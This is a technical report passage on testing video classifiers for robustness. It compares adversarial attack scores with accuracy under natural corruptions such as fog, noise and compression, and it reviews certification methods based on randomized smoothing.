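The ranking of the worst corruptions is the finding that generalizes least across benchmarks. Fog and low contrast do the most damage on Kinetics, rain on SSv2, elastic distortion on EGTEA, and glass occlusion in the daily-life videos. The rankings differ because the benchmarks include different corruptions at different strengths. Bit errors did fairly little damage in both the Kinetics tests and *GRAPE-Bench*, which is encouraging for cameras on bad connections, but they lowered scores on SSv2 by 13.4 points.

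## What attack tests say about corruption

If no corruption results are available for a classifier, there may still be results from an attack test. An attack test measures accuracy under the most harmful changes that a search can find within a norm limit. For random noise, a simple formula links this worst case to the average case. The link is much weaker for fog, low contrast and most other corruptions of a camera stream.

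### Noise near a flat boundary

A clip of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the decision boundary is the surface where the classifier's label changes. Suppose the boundary near a correctly classified clip is flat and lies at an L2 distance *d* from the clip. The shortest way to cause an error is to move the clip straight towards the boundary, in the direction of the unit vector *w*.

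Gaussian noise adds an independent amount δᵢ, with standard deviation *s*, to each number. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary can cause an error:

$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

This sum is normally distributed because each term is. Its variance is s² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 1, so its standard deviation is *s*. An error occurs when the sum exceeds *d*, which gives

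$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi(-d/s)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal value is below *z*. (Randomized smoothing uses a similar relation to compute a certified radius.)

The noise has a typical L2 norm of *s*√*n*, so its size depends on the number of dimensions, even though that number does not appear in the formula. Nearly all of the noise lies in directions that don't affect the classification. When *d* equals *s*, noise causes an error 16% of the time, and its typical norm is √*n* times that of the smallest harmful change.

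For the eight frames of the coin clip, √*n* is about 1,097. If noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels causes errors 1% of the time, the decision boundary is 2.33 × 10 = 23.3 away. The noise has a norm of about 10,970, 470 times that distance. An attacker who spread the smallest change that causes an error evenly across the clip would alter each number by only 0.02 grey levels.

Attack tests often allow each number to change by up to 8 grey levels, hundreds of times more than this attacker needs. Even if the boundary were 100 levels away, where noise with a standard deviation of 10 would practically never cause an error, the attacker could still cross it by changing each number by 0.09 levels. A classifier can therefore fail every attack in such a test and still cope well with sensor noise.

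### Random, semi-random and worst-case noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied what happens between these two extremes. In their semi-random case, chance picks *m* directions in the input space, and an attacker then finds the smallest harmful change that combines only those directions. For a flat boundary, the norm of this change is approximately

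$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; d$$

With *m* = *n*, the attacker can use any change, and the required size is the worst case, *d*. With *m* = 1, the direction is entirely random, and the required change is on the order of √*n* times larger. But an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as large as the worst case, and that change may still be invisible.

The proof also covers curved boundaries if their curvature is small enough. This condition becomes stricter as *m* shrinks, so it is hardest to meet for purely random noise. Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four image networks by measuring the smallest harmful change in random subspaces. In subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions, the average size of this change was within 10% of the prediction for every network.

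One test used a perturbation made from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". These patterns are structured rather than random, and they span only about 1/228 of the input's dimensions. Even so, a combination too faint to see changed the network's label to "Pineapple". This suggests that a family of structured changes can contain very small harmful ones, even if a typical member is harmless.

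Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested the link directly for Gaussian noise. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels) and ImageNet, that distance was close to what a flat decision boundary would predict. The main exception was a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training). Its nearest errors were farther away than its errors in noise implied, so an attack test would overstate its resistance to noise.

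A network trained to read handwritten digits departed much further from the formula. Adversarial training made it resistant to small changes, apparently because it learned to turn each pixel fully black or white. But under Gaussian noise it scored 78.2%, while an ordinary network scored 96.9%. With "pepper" noise applied to a fifth of the pixels, it scored 27.5% and the ordinary network scored 81.4%.

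One theorem in the study holds for a boundary of any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −*s*Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the coin example, that distance is again 23.3. The theorem does not give the distance from the clean clip to the nearest error.

Noise tests also help check claims about defences against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. These defences had only hidden the gradients, which many attacks use to find harmful changes. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. A claimed defence that does not improve accuracy under noise therefore deserves suspicion, and the test takes little work.

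### Why structured corruption breaks the link

Independent noise is nearly the same in every direction, so the direction of the boundary doesn't matter. Structured corruption concentrates its changes in a few directions. If the changes are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which records how the changes to different numbers vary together, the error probability becomes

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\right)$$

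The square root is the standard deviation of the corruption in the direction of the boundary. For independent noise, it is always *s*. A brightness shift adds the same random amount, with standard deviation *s*, to every number, so the square root is *s* times the absolute value of the sum of the weights in *w*. That sum can be anywhere from −√*n* to √*n*.

In the earlier coin clip example, the boundary is 23.3 away and *s* = 10. The brightness shift never causes an error if the weights add up to zero, but it causes errors almost half the time if they are all equal, because nearly every shift in the wrong direction crosses the boundary. Independent noise of the same typical size causes errors 1% of the time in both cases. An attack test estimates the distance to the boundary, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

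Real fog is even harder to fit into the formula, because it changes each clip differently and its changes may be too large for the boundary to remain flat.

Attack tests can fail to predict accuracy even on noisy images if the images are compressed after the noise is added. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It scored 57% when software added the noise just before classification, but 10% on the published images, which were JPEG-compressed after the noise was added. The two versions look almost identical. A classifier that resists independent noise may therefore not resist it in compressed video.

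### Gains on noise, losses on fog

Adversarial training allows a more direct test of whether resistance to attacks carries over to corruption. If it does, adversarially trained networks should do better than ordinary ones on all corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compares a network of each kind on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their accuracies, averaged over five severities.

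| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| All corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

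The adversarially trained network was more accurate than the ordinary network on noise and some kinds of blur, but much less accurate on fog. Its average accuracy was almost 4 points higher, yet its mean corruption error (mCE), measured relative to the ordinary network, worsened from 100% to 108%. This happened because mCE gives more weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Under fog, for instance, the error rate rose from 10% to 27%, a factor of 2.7.

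In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy more when fog or contrast corruption was more severe. Under the mildest fog, it lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 86.8%, about the same drop as on clean images. Under the strongest fog, it lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 44.2%, and under the strongest contrast corruption, from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern with Fourier analysis, which breaks a picture down into waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the picture, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. They hypothesize that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on gradual changes, which fog and low contrast disturb.

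They tested this by adding noise of fixed L2 norm at different frequencies. With noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did far worse than the adversarially trained one. They also filtered fine detail out of the input to a network. This raised accuracy from 72.7% to 89.3% under Gaussian blur but lowered it from 90.0% to 81.9% under fog, so ignoring fine detail is enough to produce a similar trade-off.

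However, two corruptions can match in both size and frequency and still require different abilities. In the same study, a network trained on noise with the frequency content of fog became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the strongest simulated fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog covers the scene in a coherent layer and lowers its contrast, which random waves of the same strength do not reproduce.

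### How strong the training attacks should be

Studies disagree about whether adversarial training improves average robustness to corruption. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training could strongly reduce this robustness in every network it tested, especially under fog and contrast corruptions. It notes that this contradicts the gains Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C.

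Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that earlier studies used networks trained with attacks that were too strong, because they took published networks without adjusting the attack size for corruption. Kireev and colleagues trained networks with different limits on the change per pixel value. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.5% accuracy, a limit of 1 grey level gave 82.7%, and the usual limit of 8 levels gave 73.8%. Training with stronger attacks reduces accuracy on clean images, and this loss eventually outweighs the gain in robustness.

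The size of the attacks doesn't explain the whole disagreement, since Ford and colleagues found a gain of almost 5 points with an off-the-shelf network. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference in results to architecture and training settings.

Limiting the L2 norm instead raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C slightly, to 83.4%. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the same method raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images gave 85.0% on CIFAR-10-C, better than either norm limit, although noise is also among the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues improved on the norm limits by replacing the norm with an approximation of LPIPS, and gained more by also altering the training images in other ways.

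Adversarial training with small attacks raised average accuracy in each of the four CIFAR-10-C groups (noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions), but accuracy under fog and contrast still fell. Someone choosing a classifier for a harbour camera would therefore need to see the fog score, not only the weather average. This may matter even more for video, since fog and low contrast caused the largest losses in the Kinetics tests by Yi and colleagues. But all these adversarial training experiments used still images, so the effect on a video classifier under fog is still an open question.

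### Attacks on 19 video classifiers

*VCR-Bench* provides a common framework for attacking video classifiers. It includes 30 networks, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and its main results cover 19 of the networks on 100 randomly chosen Kinetics-400 videos. Attacks with full access to a network could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels and had 20 steps to find a harmful change. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified videos that the network misclassifies after the attack. The table shows selected results, averaged over the attacks.

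| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| TimeSformer | 75.2% | 66.1% | 25.5% |
| TANet | 60.6% | 67.0% | 20.0% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

The attack success rate is 100% minus relative accuracy, so it can favour weak networks in the same way. The rate is 14 points lower for TSM than for UniFormerV2, but the two are almost equally accurate under attack, and UniFormerV2 is far more accurate on clean videos.

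The averages also combine very different attacks. Without a defence, five of the seven attacks in the defence experiments succeeded on 87% to 93% of videos, while the other two succeeded on 10% and 13%. An average of 66% is therefore far from the rate of any single attack, and a different mix of attacks would change it substantially. The sample is also small, so a 66% success rate for a single attack on about 75 correctly classified videos has a margin of error of about 11 points.

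TAdaFormer's lead is notable, and *VCR-Bench* suggests that how it combines information across frames makes it harder to attack. But the attacks on it used 18.9 steps on average, close to the limit of 20, so a longer search might succeed more often. Testing this explanation would also require comparing networks that differ only in how they combine frames.

The defences in the next table alter the video before it reaches the classifier. *VCR-Bench* doesn't list clean accuracy under each defence, but it equals the accuracy under attack divided by the share of attacks that fail. The two attacks shown are a standard one that follows the network's gradients and one adapted from research on image-quality measures.

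| Defence | Implied clean accuracy | Accuracy under gradient attack | Accuracy under image-quality attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Crop and resize | 74% | 9.2% | 56.0% |
| Flip | 74% | 5.5% | 10.9% |
| Shuffle frames | 74% | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Median over frames | 70% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| Rotate | 69% | 14.0% | 58.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 68% | 5.2% | 34.7% |

No defence helps much against the gradient attack. Cropping and rotation look effective against the other attack, but a defence can appear stronger than it is if the attack isn't adapted to it. *VCR-Bench* adapts its attacks to a defence only where the method allows, and the published table doesn't show which results come from adapted attacks.

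The implied clean accuracies are the closest thing to a corruption test in *VCR-Bench*, because blur and rotation are also corruptions. Blurring lowers accuracy by about 6 points and rotation by about 5. Shuffling the frames lowers it by almost nothing, which fits the earlier finding that frame order matters little on Kinetics. Shuffling would probably lower accuracy much more on SSv2.

*VCR-Bench* has no tests with fog, rain, sensor noise, video compression or lost packets, and its attack results don't seem to predict how well a network handles them. In the Kinetics tests by Yi and colleagues, TimeSformer kept the largest share of its accuracy under corruption (86.9%), and TAM, which *VCR-Bench* lists as TANet, kept the smallest (75.9%). In *VCR-Bench*, the attack success rates for these two networks differ by less than one point. The two studies used differently trained versions of the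 networks, but the comparison gives no reason to use an attack score in place of a corruption test.

### Searching for the worst natural distortion

A tester can also search for the worst case among corruptions that a camera might produce. Instead of allowing any change within a norm limit, the search varies the settings of a natural distortion, such as the position of a smear on the lens. Let θ stand for the settings, Θ for their permitted range and $c_\theta(x)$ for the corrupted clip. The strictest score is the share of clips that the classifier gets right under every setting:

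$$A_{\text{each}} = P\big(f(c_\theta(x)) = y \ \text{ for every } \theta \in \Theta\big)$$

*Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) uses two small networks to search for damage that makes a video classifier fail. One learns which frames to damage, and the other which region of each frame. The method applies Gaussian blur, dead pixels or Gaussian noise at a fixed strength, measures how the classifier's scores change, and repeats this until the classifier makes an error. It then removes any damage that isn't needed for the error.

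The search succeeded on 78% to 100% of correctly classified videos, depending on the distortion, the dataset and which of four older classifiers it targeted. These rates don't measure how often the same distortion would cause an error if placed at random, which the study did not test. The searches took between about 200 and 8,700 attempts on average, and repeated attempts alone can produce a high success rate. If a random placement causes an error only 1% of the time, 400 independent attempts have a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of finding at least one error.

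The damage may also be unlike anything a camera produces. The method can choose a different region in every frame, so a blurred patch may jump around the picture, whereas a real smear or dead pixel stays in place. A realistic search would use one position for the whole clip.

Even then, $A_{\text{each}}$ may be too strict, because it allows a different position for every clip. A camera with a smear has the same smear on all its clips, so the relevant worst case is

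$$A_{\text{fixed}} = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} P\big(f(c_\theta(x)) = y\big)$$

Suppose a smear on a camera can be in one of four positions, and each position causes errors on a different quarter of the clips. The classifier is then 75% accurate wherever the smear is, so $A_{\text{fixed}}$ is 75%. But $A_{\text{each}}$ is zero, because every clip is misclassified for one of the positions.

A worst-case search is most useful when a fault persists and nobody can predict its settings. A smear in a bad position may disable a fall detector for weeks, even if the detector scores well on average across all positions. Learned search is often unnecessary for such faults because a tester can try every position. For example, a smear 16 pixels wide has 196 separate positions in a 224 × 224 picture. The tester should then recheck the worst position on new clips, since the lowest of 196 scores is partly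 due to chance. Learned search becomes worthwhile when interacting settings, such as the position, strength and timing of several faults, have too many combinations to try.

For corruptions that change with every clip, such as shot noise, the average result is usually more informative than the worst case. A search over individual noise values is an ordinary attack because it can change every pixel value in the clip, and the pattern it finds would almost never occur by chance.

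## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Unlike an attack test, a certificate guarantees that no perturbation within a stated radius will change the predicted label. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a clip and takes the majority label. It can provide a certificate for a large network because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. However, the certified radius is far too small to contain ordinary sensor noise.

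### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier *f*. They define a smoothed classifier *g*, which returns the label that *f* gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

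1. Choose a noise level σ, a number of copies *n* and a failure rate α.
2. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common label, A.
3. Classify *n* new noisy copies and count how many receive label A.
4. From this count, compute a lower bound *p* on the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy label A. The bound is wrong with probability at most α.
5. If *p* is at most 1/2, abstain. Otherwise, return label A and the radius

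$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The count in step 3 must use new copies because A may have been the most common prediction in the first batch partly by chance.

Suppose a network receives the coin clip as 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels in three colours, with values from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, 1,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.001%, the possible results include:

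| Copies with label A | Lower bound *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9885 | Radius 0.57 |
| 950 | 0.91 | Radius 0.34 |
| 800 | 0.74 | Radius 0.16 |
| 560 | 0.49 | Abstain |

The radius applies to the smoothed classifier only. Someone who certifies *g* but runs *f* on the camera to save time has no guarantee.

### Why the radius holds

For a fixed change δ, the proof bounds how many votes label A could lose. We know only that *f* gives label A to noisy copies of *x* with probability at least *p*. The worst classifier consistent with this fact makes its errors where noisy copies of *x* + δ are likely to land but noisy copies of *x* are not. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of these two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

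This boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) from *x*. Moving the clip by δ brings it closer by ‖δ‖, so the probability of label A is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This exceeds one half if ‖δ‖ is less than *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). The discussion of attack tests uses the same relation between noise and distance, but assumes a flat boundary. That assumption isn't needed here because a flat boundary is the worst case.

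Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, *p* alone cannot justify a larger radius, because for any longer δ, some classifier with the same *p* would change its label. With more classes, the procedure is conservative because it treats all the other labels as one class. A separate upper bound on the runner-up's probability could give a larger radius.

### What fits inside the ball

Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, *p* cannot reach 1, because a finite sample never rules out rare errors. The highest possible bound is α^(1/n), which gives a maximum radius of

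$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

At a failure rate of 0.001%, this maximum grows very slowly with the number of copies:

| Noisy copies | Highest possible *p* | Largest radius | With σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.891 | 1.23σ | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.9885 | 2.28σ | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.99885 | 3.05σ | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.999885 | 3.68σ | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999885 | 4.23σ | 1.06 |

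The example clip has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values. Independent noise with standard deviation *s* has a typical norm of *s* × √602,112, or 776*s*. Even tiny changes to the whole clip therefore fall outside a radius of 0.57:

| Change to the clip | Typical L2 norm |
|---|---|
| Rounding every value to a whole grey level | 0.88 |
| Raising every value by one grey level | 3.0 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 7.8 |
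| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 78 |

The certificate covers changing any single value in a clip by up to 145 grey levels, but a camera's noise affects every value. The certificate doesn't cover even the rounding errors from storing the clip as ordinary 8-bit video.

More computing power cannot close the gap. Certifying a radius of 78 with σ = 0.25 would require a number of unanimous copies more than 20,000 digits long. With a million copies, σ would have to be about 18, and no classifier could recognize anything in that much noise, because the whole range from black to white is 1.

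Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so σ and the certified radius can grow with resolution. But the norm of sensor noise also grows with resolution. If the radius and the norm both grow with the square root of the number of input values, their ratio stays the same.

Another limitation is the shape of the certified region. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball, which extends equally in all directions, and describes variants that use uneven noise to certify regions of other shapes. The next section covers a different approach, smoothing over the settings of a corruption, such as the size of a brightness shift.

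### The noise test inside the certificate

In the best case above, the base classifier gives the same label to at least 98.85% of noisy copies. The noise in these copies has a norm of about 194, roughly 340 times the certified radius. The bound *p* is therefore more informative about resistance to sensor noise than the radius is.

If A is the correct label, *p* is a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier labels that clip correctly under Gaussian noise of strength σ. The bound needs no assumption about the decision boundary, but it applies only to Gaussian noise that is independent in every value and frame, added to the network's input after resizing, and not clipped at black and white. Real sensor noise differs from this, especially after denoising and compression.

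The bound also holds only for the σ used in the test. In 602,112 dimensions, noise of strength 0.1 has a norm near 78 and noise of strength 0.25 has a norm near 194, and the two practically never overlap. A classifier may well do better with weaker noise, but *p* does not prove it. A tester interested in noise of strength 0.1 should run the procedure with σ = 0.1 and read *p* instead of *R*.

When a smoothed classifier runs on video from a noisy camera, the base classifier receives both the camera's noise and the noise added by smoothing. If both are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the camera and 0.25 for smoothing, the total noise has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.25²), or about 0.27. The base classifier's accuracy at that noise level is the average share of votes that the correct label receives.

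One noisy copy of each clip gives an unbiased estimate of the corrupted accuracy over a test set, with the margin of error discussed earlier, so this estimate doesn't require the thousand copies. The repeated copies are useful for finding individual clips on which noise often changes the label.

### Certified accuracy and abstention

Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the fraction of test videos that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least *r*. Abstentions and wrong labels both count as failures, even if a wrong label has a large radius.

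Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They used 100,000 copies of each image for the count and a failure rate of 0.1%. For each radius, the table shows the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy.

| Best σ | Clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
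| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A larger σ makes larger radii possible but hides detail that the classifier needs, so clean accuracy falls. For any σ, the number of copies sets a maximum radius, beyond which certified accuracy is zero. A report of certified accuracy therefore needs to state σ, the number of copies and the failure rate. The failure rate applies to each certificate separately, so at 0.1%, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average.

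Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card from 2018. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues describe a faster procedure that returns only a label, and abstains if the leading label is not clearly ahead. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and was correct on 65% of images at σ = 0.25. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

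An operator has to decide how the system responds when the classifier abstains. A fall detector that raises no alarm when it abstains may miss falls, while one that does may produce many false alarms. Corrupted footage can make this problem worse because it often splits the vote and causes more abstentions. A test should therefore report abstentions on corrupted clips separately from errors.

### Smooth-Reduce on UCF-101

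*Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) applies randomized smoothing to a video classifier. The method is meant to raise *p* without retraining the network. For an image, it classifies overlapping patches and either averages their scores or takes the maximum. The combined score should vary less across noisy copies of the image than the score for a single patch, much as an ensemble of networks varies less than one network.

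At noise levels σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, Joshi and colleagues report average certified radii 1.2, 1.3 and 2.3 times as large as those of SmoothAdv, which trains the base classifier on attacked images with added noise. They also report radii 1.6, 2.3 and 3.9 times as large as those of MACER, which trains the classifier to have large certified radii.

For video, *Smooth-Reduce* uses sub-clips instead of patches. Joshi and colleagues tested this on UCF-101, a set of videos in 101 action classes. They conclude that their video certificates are meaningful, but they publish the results only in a figure.

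Overlapping sub-clips also multiply the computation. If a 64-frame video yields 13 sub-clips of 16 frames, 1,000 noisy copies require 13,000 runs of the network.

### Whether overlapping sub-clips shrink the radius

The radius in *Smooth-Reduce* may not be valid, because the proof adds noise once to the whole input, while the algorithm draws separate noise for every patch or sub-clip. The calculation below is this report's own and has not been published, so it should be confirmed independently.

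Let each frame belong to at most *m* sub-clips. Placing all the sub-clips end to end gives one long input with independent noise in every value. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to this joined input, and allows any change to it with a norm below *R*. But changing a frame of the video changes it in every sub-clip that contains it. A change δ to the video can therefore have a norm of up to √*m* × ‖δ‖ in the joined input, and the guarantee covers only

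$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If 16-frame sub-clips start every four frames, most frames belong to four of them. The largest radius in the coin example then falls from 0.57 to 0.28.

One example suggests that the problem is real and not just the result of a cautious proof. Suppose each of the four sub-clips is the whole clip, and the classifier has a flat boundary at distance *d*. Averaging the scores of four independently noisy copies halves the noise, so the probability of the correct label is Φ(2*d*/σ). The usual formula gives a radius of 2*d*, but a change only slightly larger than *d* can cross the boundary.

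Drawing the noise once for the whole video and then cutting out the sub-clips would restore the full radius. But overlapping sub-clips would then share some of their noise, so averaging would cancel less of it and *p* might fall. Sub-clips that don't overlap have *m* = 1 and avoid the problem.

### A guarantee for a continuous stream

A similar effect appears in a published proof for models that classify a moving window of recent input. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, bound the loss in average performance over a whole stream. If the window contains *w* items, one changed item can affect up to *w* predictions. For Gaussian noise of strength σ and an average change of L2 norm ε per item, the loss is at most

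$$w\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The bound does not depend on the length of the stream. An attacker may even concentrate the changes on a few critical moments, as long as the average stays below ε.

The method needs only one noisy copy per prediction, so it is fast enough for live video. It guarantees average performance but doesn't certify any single label. Kumar and colleagues tested it on spoken words and motion-sensor readings, not on video. They obtained useful guarantees, which were stronger with smaller windows.

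The bound is weak for camera input. With a window of 16 frames and σ = 0.25, it allows a loss of 10 percentage points when the average change per frame is 0.0039, equivalent to changing a single value in each frame by one grey level. Sensor noise of strength 0.1 has a norm of about 19 in one 112 × 112 frame, which is large enough for the bound to allow performance to fall to zero.

### Removing the noise before classification

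Large certified radii require a base classifier that stays accurate under heavy noise, and a network trained on clean clips usually doesn't. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of that network instead of retraining it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the certificate remains valid. The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier *f*, so *f* can be the denoiser and the network combined.

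*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so they have learned to handle many noise levels. *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image.
2. Multiply the result by √*a*, where σ² = (1 − *a*)/*a*, so that it matches a noise level from the diffusion model's training. For σ = 0.25, *a* is 0.94.
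3. Denoise the image with the diffusion model.
4. Classify the denoised image.

Running the diffusion model through all its remaining steps is slow, and according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, errors accumulate along the way. Taking a single large step avoids both problems. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) uses this approach on sound recordings and reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods in most of its tests.

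On images, the diffusion approach gave the best certified accuracy known in 2022 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The denoiser and classifier together processed 825 images a second on an A100 data-centre graphics card. At that speed, processing the 10,000 copies used for each ImageNet image takes about 12 seconds. Processing a 16-frame clip as 16 separate images would take more than three minutes.

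Using fewer copies saves time. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) reports that using far fewer copies reduces the radius only slightly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds minimal loss with a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number.

Classifying fewer noisy copies of a clip saves computation but shrinks the certified radius, and the loss is greatest for clips with the largest radii. At a failure rate of 0.1%, cutting the copies from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the radius from 0.83σ to 0.70σ if 80% of them receive the same label, and from 3.81σ to 2.46σ if all of them do.

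There is little evidence on denoised smoothing for video. *VCR-Bench* includes randomized smoothing and VideoPure, a diffusion-based method that cleans attacked videos, among its ten defences, but its published results cover neither and contain no certified radii. In the newest work on images, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) bounds how far an attack can rotate the features of a vision encoder, which is useful when several tasks share one encoder. But its guarantee still applies mainly to input changes with a small L2 norm.

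A denoiser can still be useful for a noisy camera even when the certified radius tells us little about that camera. If the denoiser raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.95 at the camera's noise level, it makes the system much more reliable under that noise.

### Certificates for damaged or missing frames

Smoothing can use random selection instead of added noise. *MMCert* (2024) classifies many random subsets of the input's basic elements, such as video frames, and takes a vote. The guarantee holds up to a set number of changed frames, however much each one changes, so it can cover frames that are black, frozen or full of broken blocks.

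The argument rests on samples that avoid the damage. If *r* of *T* frames change and each sample contains *k* frames, the probability that a sample contains no changed frame is

$$q = \binom{T-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{T}{k}$$

Only the other samples can receive a different label, so the probability of label A falls by at most 1 − *q*. A remains the majority label if *p* exceeds 1/2 + (1 − *q*). This is a video-only simplification of *MMCert*, which handles several kinds of input at once. The same condition covers *r* missing frames if the procedure draws its samples from the frames that remain.

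One of the datasets in *MMCert*, RAVDESS, contains recordings of people speaking with different emotions. Each clip has 108 image frames in 3.6 seconds, which gives these limits:

| Frames per sample | Most damaged frames a guarantee can cover | *p* needed for 5 damaged frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 67.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 82.5% |
| 16 | 4 | No guarantee |

Smaller samples can certify robustness to more corruption because they are more likely to miss the corrupted parts of the video, but they also give the classifier less information. This would probably reduce accuracy more on SSv2 than on Kinetics.

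In the packet-loss example, losing part of an I-frame damaged 30 frames. With two frames per sample, a guarantee against 30 damaged frames requires a *p* above 98%. The 108 frames form only 5,778 pairs, so a tester could run them all and calculate the vote exactly, with no failure rate. With eight frames per sample, the guarantee would cover only about a quarter of a second of damage.

*RNN-Guard* (2023), which certifies networks that process a sequence one item at a time, proves that robustness to changes in many frames implies robustness to changes in one, but not the reverse. A certificate for a single damaged frame therefore does not guarantee robustness to a burst of lost packets. Sampling frames also gives no guarantee against fog, a dirty lens or sensor noise, because these can affect every frame, and so every sample.

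## Guarantees for a specified corruption

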